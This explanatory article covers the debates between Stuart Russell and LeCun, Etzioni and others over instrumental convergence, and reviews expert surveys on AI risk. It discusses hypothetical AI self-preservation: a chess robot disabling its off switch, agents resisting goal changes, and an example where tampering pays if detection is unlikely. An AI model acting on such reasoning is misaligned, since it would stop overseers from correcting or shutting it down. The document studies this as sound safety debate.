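# Stuart Russell's public debates with LeCun, Etzioni and others over whether AI would resist being switched off

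## What is instrumental convergence, and who argued about it?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to share some intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. If the claim holds, a capable machine may have a reason to stop people from switching it off, even though its task is harmless and nobody gave it a survival instinct. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its present name in 2012.

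Stuart Russell, a computer science professor at the University of California, Berkeley, became the argument's most prominent defender among AI researchers. From 2016 on, he publicly debated this claim and the wider worry about advanced AI with colleagues who thought the danger was remote or easy to prevent. The two main exchanges were a 2016 dispute over Oren Etzioni's survey of AI researchers and a 2019 Facebook thread with Yann LeCun and several others.

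### The vocabulary

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal only because it helps achieve something else. For example, a student may get up at six to revise for a medical exam without liking early mornings.

AI engineers usually express a goal as an objective function, a numerical score that they build or train a system to maximize. A shop that pays its staff only by the number of sales gives them something close to an objective function.

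Much of the argument uses a mathematical model of choice called a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, the actions open to the agent in each state, the chances that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for what happens. For a commuter, the state might be her location, the time and the weather, the actions are taking the bus and cycling, the chances include the bus getting stuck, and the reward is one point for arriving on time. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, such as "cycle, unless it is raining, and then take the early bus". The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected total reward, E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The rewards as written determine which policy is optimal, so anything they leave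 out, such as whether she splashes pedestrians, has no effect.

Russell calls the usual way of building AI the standard model. People give a machine a fixed objective, assuming they know the objective fully, and the machine works out how to achieve it. His everyday examples are winning a game of chess and getting to the airport, according to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026). When he used the term in the 2019 thread, he told his opponents to check the textbook. This was partly a joke, since he and Peter Norvig wrote the textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which is used by over 1,500 universities, according to Bennett School's *Stuart Russell*.

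### What Omohundro and Bostrom claimed

In *The Basic AI Drives*, which appeared in print in February 2008, Omohundro (2007) argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm. He expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to have several "drives", which he defined as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His example was a chess-playing robot. In a March 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) defined an intelligent system as anything that picks the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whether engineers built it from neural networks or logical rules. A robot that is turned off can't play chess, so actions that let people turn it off score very low by the robot's own measure, and it will act to prevent them. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced the argument to a single conditional about chess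 and the off switch, and added that his nine-year-old nephew could follow it and explain it to his friends.

The conditional is easy to defend, but the assumption that advanced AI will consistently pursue one goal needs more support. Omohundro used an argument from economics. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles, burning fuel without ever ending up better off by its own standards, and anyone who notices can take its money. On his account, the expected utility theorem shows that an agent avoids such losses only if it behaves as though it were maximising the expected value of a single score. He argued that a system able to inspect and rewrite itself would have an incentive to remove its inconsistencies, and so would tend to become a maximiser. Bostrom thought this pressure was weaker, because an agent that never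 expects to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by holding some incoherent beliefs, and fixing them takes effort.

Bostrom (2012) made a more guarded claim in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argued that certain instrumental goals raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He paired this with the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, even counting the grains of sand on a beach. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* repeated both ideas to a much larger readership. The title is his term for an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. The philosophical draft *Instrumental Convergence?* describes Bostrom as humble about what a superintelligence would want but much less so about the means it would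 use.

The two men's lists of intermediate goals overlap almost entirely:

- Self-preservation. Bostrom's version applies to an agent whose final goal reaches some way into the future. If the agent is still around later, it can often do more for the goal, so it has a reason to still be around. An agent that places no value on its own survival would, "under a fairly wide range of conditions", still care about it to some degree.
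- Keeping its goals unchanged. The chess robot in Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) resists an attempt to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Bostrom considered this goal more basic than survival for software, which can copy itself and need not care about any one copy. Both men listed exceptions. An agent might, for instance, change its goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain, and Omohundro thought that a system facing shutdown might accept a change of goals as the lesser loss.
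- Resources. Energy, matter, space and computing power help with nearly everything. Even a machine built to make just 32 paperclips could go on using resources to check and recheck its count, Bostrom noted, so long as doing so cost it nothing and it had nothing better to do. He also said that an agent without cheap ways of getting resources, or one with strong competitors, might find the effort not worth its price.
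- Better abilities. Omohundro wrote of self-improvement. Bostrom divided the idea into better thinking and better technology, which brings his list to five. Here too he allowed exceptions: an agent with reliable expert advice on hand may have little use for more intelligence of its own.

Omohundro's version is stronger than Bostrom's. Omohundro said in 2008 that almost every sufficiently powerful system would develop these tendencies and that the chess robot "will resist being turned off", though his definition leaves room for designers to counteract them. Bostrom wrote "likely" and "many". He also disliked the word "drive", because it suggests that the agent feels an urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with nearly all their plans, and nobody says that they have a drive to do it. His objection is directly relevant to the later quarrel, in which one side kept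 talking about instincts and the other kept replying that it had never meant instincts.

### A reason to avoid shutdown is not yet a catastrophe

These debates involve two claims that should be treated separately. The first is that having a goal gives a machine a reason to avoid shutdown. The second is that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, perhaps an existential one, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second claim requires much more support than the first.

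Suppose the chess robot can play one game a day for 100 days and scores one point per game, and its owner plans to unplug it after day 10. If it does nothing, it scores 10. If it spends the first day disabling the plug, it scores 99, so the optimal policy is to disable the plug. Now suppose the owner has a 95 per cent chance of catching the robot tampering and would scrap it on the spot. The expected score from tampering is then 0.05 × 99, or just under 5 points, so the optimal policy is to leave the plug alone. The robot still has a reason to stay on, since 99 games score more than 10, but the risk of being caught outweighs it. Tampering would become the better policy again if the owner became careless or the robot became better at hiding what it did.

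The argument that this would lead to catastrophe also assumes that real AI systems plan ahead for a goal in something like this way, that their designers fail to give them strong enough incentives to act otherwise, that the systems can defeat whatever people do to stop them, and that the damage is vast. Each of these assumptions can be disputed on its own. Bostrom was explicit that convergence lets us predict that an agent will pursue the shared intermediate goals, but not the particular acts by which it will do so. He also wrote that an agent whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation yields the most digits, and would turn on them once it expected more digits from destroying them. That conclusion assumes that the agent has both such a goal and the power to act on it.

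Sceptics' objections fall on both sides of this line. Yampolskiy (2021) collected several dozen of them in *AI Risk Skepticism*. One is that somebody has to program in a drive for self-preservation, which denies that the goal alone gives a machine any reason to avoid shutdown. Others are that people can always turn a machine off, or can reprogram it if they dislike what it does. Someone who makes those two objections can accept everything Omohundro said about the chess robot and still expect no disaster. LeCun made objections of both kinds, and much of the confusion in his exchanges with Russell comes from switching between the two without saying so.

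### The people

Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in 2016, the year of the first exchange. He was still its director in November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026).

Yann LeCun ran AI research at Facebook when the dispute began and was the company's chief AI scientist by 2019. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for their work on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, which is the basis of present-day AI. He has since left the company, now called Meta, and set up AMI Labs, where he is executive chairman. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reported that he regards large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, as a dead end.

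Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, was partly a participant and partly a moderator in 2019. He pressed LeCun to answer Russell, then summarized both positions for the others to correct. Since 2025 he has also led LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to develop safer AI.

Anthony Zador, who wrote the 2019 article with LeCun that set off the Facebook thread, is a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York State. Etzioni is an AI researcher who in 2016 ran the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle; he stepped down in 2022. LeCun and Bengio were the only deep learning pioneers in these debates, and Bengio did not simply side with LeCun, so it is wrong to describe the debates as Russell against the pioneers of deep learning. Yampolskiy calls Etzioni an early leader in AI safety, and in 1994 Etzioni and Daniel Weld wrote about how to keep software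 agents from doing harm.

Francesca Rossi, who joined the 2019 thread, led IBM's work on AI ethics at the time and has stayed with the company. Allan Dafoe, Russell's co-author in 2016, was a political scientist at Yale who studied the international politics of AI and later moved to Google DeepMind. Elliot Olds, a less famous participant, put the instrumental convergence argument to LeCun under the Facebook post and complained that LeCun had never addressed it, which drew Russell into the discussion. The thread survives in readable form because Ben Pace copied it to the forum LessWrong as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

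### The exchanges in order

- September 2016: Etzioni publishes his survey of AI researchers in *MIT Technology Review*.
- November 2016: Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, reply in the same magazine.
- 2017: Russell criticises LeCun by name in *Vanity Fair*, using the example of a robot told to fetch coffee.
- September 2019: LeCun and Zador publish "Don't Fear the Terminator" in *Scientific American*.
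- Autumn 2019: Russell, LeCun, Zador, Bengio and Rossi argue about the article on LeCun's Facebook page.
- June 2023: Bengio and LeCun take opposite sides in a public Munk Debate in Toronto on whether AI is an existential threat.
- October and November 2026: LeCun, in an interview with Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, and Russell, at a summit in India, speak separately about AI agents that have escaped their operators' control.

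## What did Etzioni's 2016 survey ask, and what did it show?

The first exchange was about what AI researchers believe. On 20 September 2016, *MIT Technology Review* published Etzioni's article *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. In it, he traced many of that year's newspaper headlines about killer AI to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He distrusted the book's figures on expert opinion, which gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2040, so he put a question to leading researchers himself.

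In early March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, had sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers whom it honours for significant and sustained work. There was only one question. After quoting Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, Etzioni asked: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows replied, a response rate of 41 per cent. He published percentages, which correspond to these numbers of people:

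| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Forty-four of the 80 respondents chose to give their names. They included Geoffrey Hinton, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig, Russell's textbook co-author.

According to *Etzioni 2016 survey*, a summary by the Berkeley research group AI Impacts, the fellows seem to have picked from these four options, though Etzioni may have sorted their answers into groups afterwards. Either way, the third group has no upper limit. It includes anyone who expected superintelligence in 2042, as well as the fellow who commented, "Way, way, way more than 25 years. Centuries most likely. But not never."

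### From dates to danger

Etzioni added the last two rows together and concluded that for 92.5 per cent of respondents superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He ended by saying the available data did not support predictions of superintelligence within that horizon. His survey supports that conclusion if 25 years is a reasonable limit for the foreseeable horizon.

The headline makes a different claim, that experts see no threat. This follows from the dates only if nobody regards something more than 25 years away as a threat. If one of the surveyed fellows expected superintelligence in 2050 and thought there was a one in three chance that it would destroy civilisation, she would have answered "more than 25 years" and been counted among the experts who see no threat.

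The 20 fellows who answered "never" presumably didn't see superintelligence as a threat, since they thought it would never exist. The other 60 could have held any view about the danger. From the survey alone, the share of respondents who saw a threat could have been anything from zero to 75 per cent.

The article was milder than its headline. Etzioni listed the potential risk of superintelligence among the "many valid concerns about AI", and he warned that survey results depend heavily on how questions are worded and who is asked. AI Impacts cites the article under a softer title, "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think". Both titles are about threat, but Etzioni had asked only when superintelligence would arrive.

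### Dafoe and Russell's reply

Dafoe and Russell began by saying that Etzioni had missed the argument of Bostrom's book. Bostrom had written that his case did not depend on a breakthrough being close or on anyone being able to predict its date, so a survey about dates could not refute it, however well it was done. Dafoe and Russell thought the book was influential because it explained how a superintelligent machine could do enormous harm and why people should start work on the problem well in advance.

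They then turned to the survey. Etzioni promised in his subtitle to give the views of "the people who should really know" on whether AI threatens humanity, but he had not asked anybody that question, whereas Bostrom had.

Their best evidence was Russell himself, who was one of the fellows surveyed and had answered "more than 25 years". Etzioni's reasoning therefore counted one of the best-known people worried about AI among the experts who saw no threat. It would have counted Bostrom too, because he had written that the typical dates in his own surveys gave too little weight to late arrival. Russell's case shows that an expert can give a distant date and still see a threat, so Etzioni's inference is invalid, but it doesn't show how many other respondents shared Russell's worry.

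Dafoe and Russell also argued that the two surveys agreed with each other, and the figures support this. Müller and Bostrom ran the poll behind the book's numbers in 2012 and 2013 and reported it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked when there would be an even chance of machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Among the most cited AI researchers who answered, the median date was 2050. Superintelligence is a much higher bar and could hardly come first, so someone who gave that date should have thought it unlikely by 2041, 25 years after Etzioni's survey. That person would have answered Etzioni's question with "more than 25 years" or "never". Etzioni's results were therefore what one would expect if Bostrom's were right, and could not refute them.

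Finally, they added 7.5 and 67.5 per cent and wrote that Etzioni's headline could just as easily have been that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. This works as a joke about headlines, but "inevitable" goes too far. A fellow who thought superintelligence 60 per cent likely to arrive some day could reasonably have answered "more than 25 years". The survey supports the claim that three quarters of the respondents expected superintelligence at some point, and that most of them expected a long wait. A survey of dates can't settle whether a wait of that length is a reason not to worry.

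### What Etzioni conceded

The magazine printed a short response from Etzioni, dated 2 November 2016, below Dafoe and Russell's article. He apologised only for quoting an anonymous fellow who called Bostrom a "professional scare monger" and compared him to Donald Trump. Dafoe and Russell had accused Etzioni of a personal attack. He said that he should not have used the quotation and that Bostrom had accepted his emailed apology.

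Etzioni presented the rest as agreement. He wrote that scientists should judge claims about AI risk by data, and that his article had offered "unique data on this topic". He added that all three of them thought the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, though they still differed on many details and "time will tell".

Etzioni's brief, friendly response did not answer Dafoe and Russell's main criticism, because he did not explain how a survey without a question about danger could show that experts saw no danger. Nor did he mention Russell's answer, or that Bostrom had asked the question Etzioni left out. He repeated his original mistake by claiming to have data on risk, when his data were about dates. He may not have wanted to prolong the quarrel.

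### Did the reply overstate its own evidence?

Dafoe and Russell wrote that Bostrom "surveyed the top 100 most cited AI researchers", and that more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. A reader could easily take this to mean that more than 50 eminent researchers held this view.

In fact Müller and Bostrom wrote to 100 and heard from 29. More than half of the respondents could thus be as few as 15 people. The top 100 were also only one of four groups in the poll, and the groups gave quite different answers about bad outcomes. The last two columns show the average probability that each group gave:

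| Group | Invited | Answered | "On balance bad" | "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 17% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 12% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 | 13% | 6% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 13% | 8% |

For the most cited authors, the two kinds of bad outcome add up to 21 per cent on average, which doesn't show how many people gave at least 15 per cent. The average would be 21 per cent if all 29 had given that answer, but also if seven had answered 87 per cent and the other 22 had answered zero. So the published paper neither confirms nor contradicts the claim that "more than half" gave at least 15 per cent. The claim may still be correct, since Müller and Bostrom put their raw data online and Dafoe and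 Russell mention a detailed analysis of their own.

The reply overstated its evidence in two ways. It gave the number of people invited but not the number who answered. It also left out that the same 29 people gave good outcomes an average probability of 60 per cent, and that most of the 21 per cent was for outcomes short of catastrophe. Even with those facts included, Etzioni's headline that experts see no threat is hard to defend, because some of the most cited people in the field gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 8 per cent.

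Etzioni's complaints about Bostrom's numbers were partly right. He said that Bostrom had not given response rates or the wording of the questions, but Müller and Bostrom's paper gives both. He also objected to the reliance on data from Greece, naming the conference in Thessaloniki and the Greek association, but he never mentioned the 100 most cited authors, the group most like the fellows he surveyed himself. He had better grounds for suspecting the mix of respondents. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) makes the same criticism. Only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts, and the largest and most enthusiastic group came from conferences on artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's. That group also gave the highest probability of catastrophe, three times the figure for the most cited authors. Etzioni's 80 replies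 from senior researchers were a better sample than Bostrom's 29 for finding out what such people thought about danger, but he didn't ask them about it.

The question was also an old one. Müller and Bostrom cite a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the British AI pioneer Donald Michie reported in 1973. Asked about the risk of intelligent machines taking over human affairs, about half of those who answered called it negligible and most of the rest called it substantial.

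### Surveys that do ask about danger

Another 2016 survey, AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, did ask about bad outcomes. Katja Grace and John Salvatier conducted it with three collaborators, including Russell's co-author Dafoe. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that machines better than people at every task would have an extremely bad effect on humanity, such as extinction, and a 20 per cent chance of an extremely good one.

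Grace's team repeated the survey on a much larger scale in October 2023. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) reported answers from 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was again 5 per cent, and 38 per cent of respondents put it at 10 per cent or more, but 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

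Most researchers in this later and broader group do not expect a catastrophe, which is roughly what Etzioni wanted the public to know. But more than half see at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and people would not normally say that a risk of that size is no threat. His headline was wrong about this group, and the 5 per cent median from 2016 suggests that it was already wrong about many researchers when he published it.

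Grace and colleagues also asked about Russell's argument, which they summed up as the worry that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54 per cent of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 per cent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents generally did not think it more valuable to work on now than other problems. Many seem to have agreed with Russell about the problem and with his critics about the timing.

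Respondents gave less support to instrumental convergence itself. The team listed eleven traits and asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of them in 2043. The median respondent rated only one, "take actions to attain power", below an even chance. 55 per cent of respondents said that people's concerns about future AI risks came to a large extent, or almost entirely, from misunderstandings of AI research.

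Other surveys have produced lower numbers. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which machine learning researchers gave an extremely bad outcome a median probability of 2 per cent. In a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language, 36 per cent agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. In a forecasting project the same year, AI experts gave a median probability of 3 per cent to AI causing human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate prediction, gave 0.38 per cent. The figure depends on the question and on who answers it.

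### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some of them, respondents had to assume that machines able to outperform people at every task will one day exist, which not all researchers accept. He added that most respondents were probably not doing a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey didn't specify how AI was supposed to cause extinction.

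The point about assumptions is a good one. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that such machines will exist, and a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if they do. The survey would record 10 per cent, but her overall estimate of the risk is 5 per cent. For someone like the 20 fellows who told Etzioni "never", the recorded figure would describe a world they don't expect. The same objection applies to the Müller and Bostrom figures in Dafoe and Russell's reply, since that poll also told people to assume that human-level machines would exist.

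It does not apply to all of the 2023 results. Grace and colleagues also gave each participant one of three questions about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, without telling them to assume anything. The plainest version was about the probability that future AI advances would cause this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent among the 1,321 people who answered it. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

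The answers were also inconsistent between versions of the question. One version asked about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control advanced AI, which is close to Russell's concern. AI advances could cause such an outcome in other ways too, so the probability of this version cannot be higher than that of the general case. Yet its median was 10 per cent, twice that of the general question. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted himself, but groups chosen at random should not differ this much if their answers reflect settled beliefs. The more vivid wording probably produced higher answers.

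In *FAQ*, a later defence of her methods, Grace responds to the suspicion that worried people were more likely to take part. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey. Among people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median was still 5 per cent. That is good evidence that activists did not create the result. It doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, and one could object that estimates from people who have hardly thought about a subject aren't worth much. Grace accepts that the forecasts are unreliable, but she says they disprove a belief she often met, that nobody who works in AI is worried.

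Grace also discusses an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of extinction risk nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as the chance of being killed by lightning. She doubts that this explains away her results, since someone who meant a tiny probability would more likely enter 0 or 1 per cent than 5. Only one study had found the effect, but it is a reason to treat the 5 per cent as a sign of real concern rather than a measurement.

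Forecast dates are just as sensitive to wording. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the team asked about every occupation instead, the date moved to 2116. The two milestones are nearly the same, but the first date is 24 years after the survey and the second is 93. Etzioni asked a single question with a cut-off at 25 years, so a small change in wording could have produced very different results.

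### Do AI researchers know the argument?

None of this shows whether researchers have considered the argument about the off switch. Field (2025) examined that directly in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had written machine learning papers, and got 111 responses, about two thirds of them from academic researchers. His summary reports that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence.

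Field's data show that more than 21 per cent of respondents had heard of the term. He gave them five options, from "never heard of it" to "know it well", and 21 per cent chose one of the top two. Another 63 per cent had either never heard of the term or had only heard of it, and the remaining 16 per cent presumably knew a little. So at least 37 per cent had heard of it, and the true figure must be higher, because Field combined those who had only heard of the term with those who never had. Still, nearly two thirds of these experts did not know even a little about an idea that Russell had been defending in public for almost a decade.

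People can understand an argument without knowing its name. When Field described the idea in ordinary words, 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would "spontaneously emerge" in sufficiently advanced AI. His wording is unfortunate, because Omohundro and Bostrom derived self-preservation from having a goal, so someone who accepts their reasoning might still reject a spontaneous drive. Thirty-five per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Safety researchers rejected this almost unanimously, averaging 1.29 on a scale from 1 to 5, while academics averaged 2.93, close to the middle.

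Field found that people who knew the safety literature tended to worry more, and suggested that much scepticism comes from not knowing it. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks overstated was weak, at −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. About a tenth of the sample were safety researchers, who know the vocabulary because of their job.

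He also tested whether reading an argument changes minds by giving each participant one of four texts. Participants found an excerpt from Russell the most convincing, but opinions moved only slightly after any of the readings, and the sample was too small to show that the change was real. In any case, unfamiliarity with the argument is a poor explanation for LeCun's scepticism, because he heard it from Russell himself.

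### Surveys in 2026

Grace ran her survey again in 2024, but the results were still to come when she wrote her defence of it. The 2023 edition remains the usual reference point. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) reports 241 AI models' answers to the plain extinction question and compares them with those of the researchers surveyed in 2023.

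Newer surveys ask different questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of AI experts estimated in May and June 2026 the chance that, by 2100, AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median was 2 per cent if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid, meaning that systems can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. This answers part of Dietterich's objection, because the survey specifies what the machines can do before asking how dangerous they are.

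*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts, surveyed in three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if things continue as usual. The threshold for catastrophe is much lower than in the earlier surveys, so this result is less alarming than it sounds in comparison. A million deaths or a financial loss of 100 billion dollars would both count, and a cyberattack might cause such a loss without any machine resisting its operators.

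## Was it too early to worry?

Several of Russell's critics thought the danger from AI could be real but was too remote to work on. They gave three reasons: it is a long way off, nobody can do useful work on it before there is a design to study, and talking about it draws attention away from the harm AI does now. Any of these can be true while the others are false. For example, a city may be a century from its next great flood and still have useful work to do, such as keeping houses off the flood plain.

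### Who made each claim

In 2016, Etzioni put superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon", meaning more than 25 years away, but he did not call the danger imaginary. Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, quoted him as saying that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" on a scale of 50 to 100 years or more.

Andrew Ng, who taught AI at Stanford and was then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made the most famous remark. He told the news site Fusion that he didn't work on the problem of evil AI for the same reason that he wasn't "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He thought evil AI might come in hundreds or thousands of years, but that was too far away for him to know how to work on it productively. The interview is now online as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, and Robohub (2015) carried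 it on 27 February.

Ng repeated the comparison for years, usually without that last part. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported a one-sentence version about killer robots. In a written answer, *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, Ng added that "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" The short versions emphasize how far off the problem is, but the original was at least as much about there being nothing useful to do about it.

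LeCun made the same point in the 2019 thread. He wrote that until somebody had "a hint of a beginning of a design" for autonomous machines of any real intelligence, "we are arguing about the sex of angels", an expression for a pointless dispute.

Zador and LeCun made the complaint about distraction in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the Scientific American article that started the thread. They listed weapons, lost jobs and growing inequality, and called all of them more concerning than an accidental robot takeover. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), Ng had already said that hype about evil AI was covering up the more serious problem of people losing their jobs to software.

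### The time needed to prepare

Dafoe and Russell did not dispute that superintelligence was far off. They replied that pointing to a long-term risk is different from calling it imminent, and that none of the famous people who had raised this one, from Alan Turing to Marvin Minsky, had said that superintelligence was close. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, had already argued for starting early in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). He and Bostrom expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did, but they wanted work to begin anyway because they thought making it safe would probably take several decades.

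A distant arrival date for dangerous AI doesn't by itself show that worrying is premature, because it also matters how long people need to prepare. Suppose that dangerous AI will arrive in 50 years. If people need 10 years to prepare, they can safely do nothing for 40, but if they need 60, they should have started 10 years ago.

Nobody knows when the danger will arrive. Suppose preparation takes 30 years and the danger is equally likely to arrive in 20, 50 or 80 years. People who start now will be ready in two of the three cases, while people who wait 25 years will be ready in only one.

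Ng and LeCun could answer that work goes much faster once there is a design to study. Suppose a design appears ten years before the danger. If the work then takes five years, waiting does no harm. If it takes 30 years and every part needs the design, it will finish 20 years late whatever people do. But if 20 of those 30 years' work can be done without the design, starting early enough means finishing on time instead of 20 years late.

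The argument that we can't usefully work on the problem yet is reassuring only if the problem will be quick to solve. LeCun thought it would be, telling Russell that the bad behaviour was "easily avoidable by simple terms in the objective", and that controlling autonomous AI would be "much, much easier" than controlling people and their organisations. But if it is pointless to argue about machines that nobody has designed, it is also too early to be so confident that they will be easy to control.

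### What early work could achieve

Russell answered in 2019 that people can foresee trouble from a system that is better at achieving its objectives, even if they don't know how it will achieve them. He proposed that people stop building systems that optimise a fixed objective.

A navigation app that scores routes only by travel time shows what he had in mind. A weak version compares three main roads. A stronger one compares every street in the city and sends thousands of drivers past a primary school because that way is a minute quicker. Before anyone built the stronger version, the city council could foresee this risk without knowing how it would search, and could ask for a better way of scoring routes. But the council couldn't predict which school would get the traffic, test a fix, or be certain of any harm, since the quickest route might happen to avoid schools.

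The argument therefore justifies a general warning and some research into alternatives, provided that future machines optimise a fixed objective. LeCun challenged that condition, replying that trained systems of the time did not pursue their objectives.

Bengio agreed with LeCun that such machines were "not for tomorrow", but he thought it was "not too early to start thinking about these issues". He suggested research on how machines could learn moral values as one place to start. He also worried that as AI systems and companies grew more powerful, a badly chosen objective would do more damage and leave less time to react.

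Etzioni had done some early work himself, publishing a paper with Weld in 1994, long before most people had software agents. A commenter on *Response to Oren Etzioni*, a reply to his 2020 article, adds that some knowledge is useful only if it comes early. If one route to human-level AI is easier to make safe than another, researchers need to know that before the industry commits to one.

Other work had to wait, because nobody in 2016 could run experiments on today's AI agents, which use language models and take instructions in ordinary English. A researcher who spent that year working on safeguards for game-playing programs might have had to discard much of that work.

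### Atoms, climate and meltdowns

Dafoe and Russell draw an analogy with nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist in the world, dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction, in which neutrons released by one atom split others. Detailed designs for reactors and bombs followed within a few years.

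Rutherford was right that the methods of his day, which involved firing particles at atoms, used far more energy than they released. But he wrongly assumed that nobody would find another method. Ng's remark in 2015 that he saw no "realistic path from the stuff we work on today" to evil AI has the same weakness, especially because he also said that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms.

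But Dafoe and Russell chose a case from 1933 in which an expert's "never" was proved wrong almost at once, and it doesn't show how often that happens. Etzioni could point to a case in which people expected a breakthrough too soon. In Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), he recalled that when a program first proved theorems in logic in the 1950s, people thought human-level intelligence must be close.

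Szilard's example also shows how little a pioneer can do. He didn't know which element would sustain a chain reaction, and physicists didn't discover uranium fission until the end of 1938. In the meantime he had no reactor to make safe, but he could try to control who knew about the idea. He patented it and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

Their second analogy was climate change. By Etzioni's logic, they argued, people should ignore that too, because its catastrophic risks are more than 25 years away. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks distance alone is enough reason to ignore a risk. But climate scientists can measure the warming and know its cause, and greenhouse gases build up, so each year of delay makes the problem worse. Nobody in 2016 could measure how close dangerous AI was, and it is much less clear how much harm a year's delay would have done.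 Muehlhauser made the comparison more cautiously. He wrote that AI risk might be where climate research was in 1975, or it might be like the damage to the ozone layer, which looked serious in 1980 and which countries then dealt with by treaty. He also accepted that the technical problem might look less daunting after a few more decades of research.

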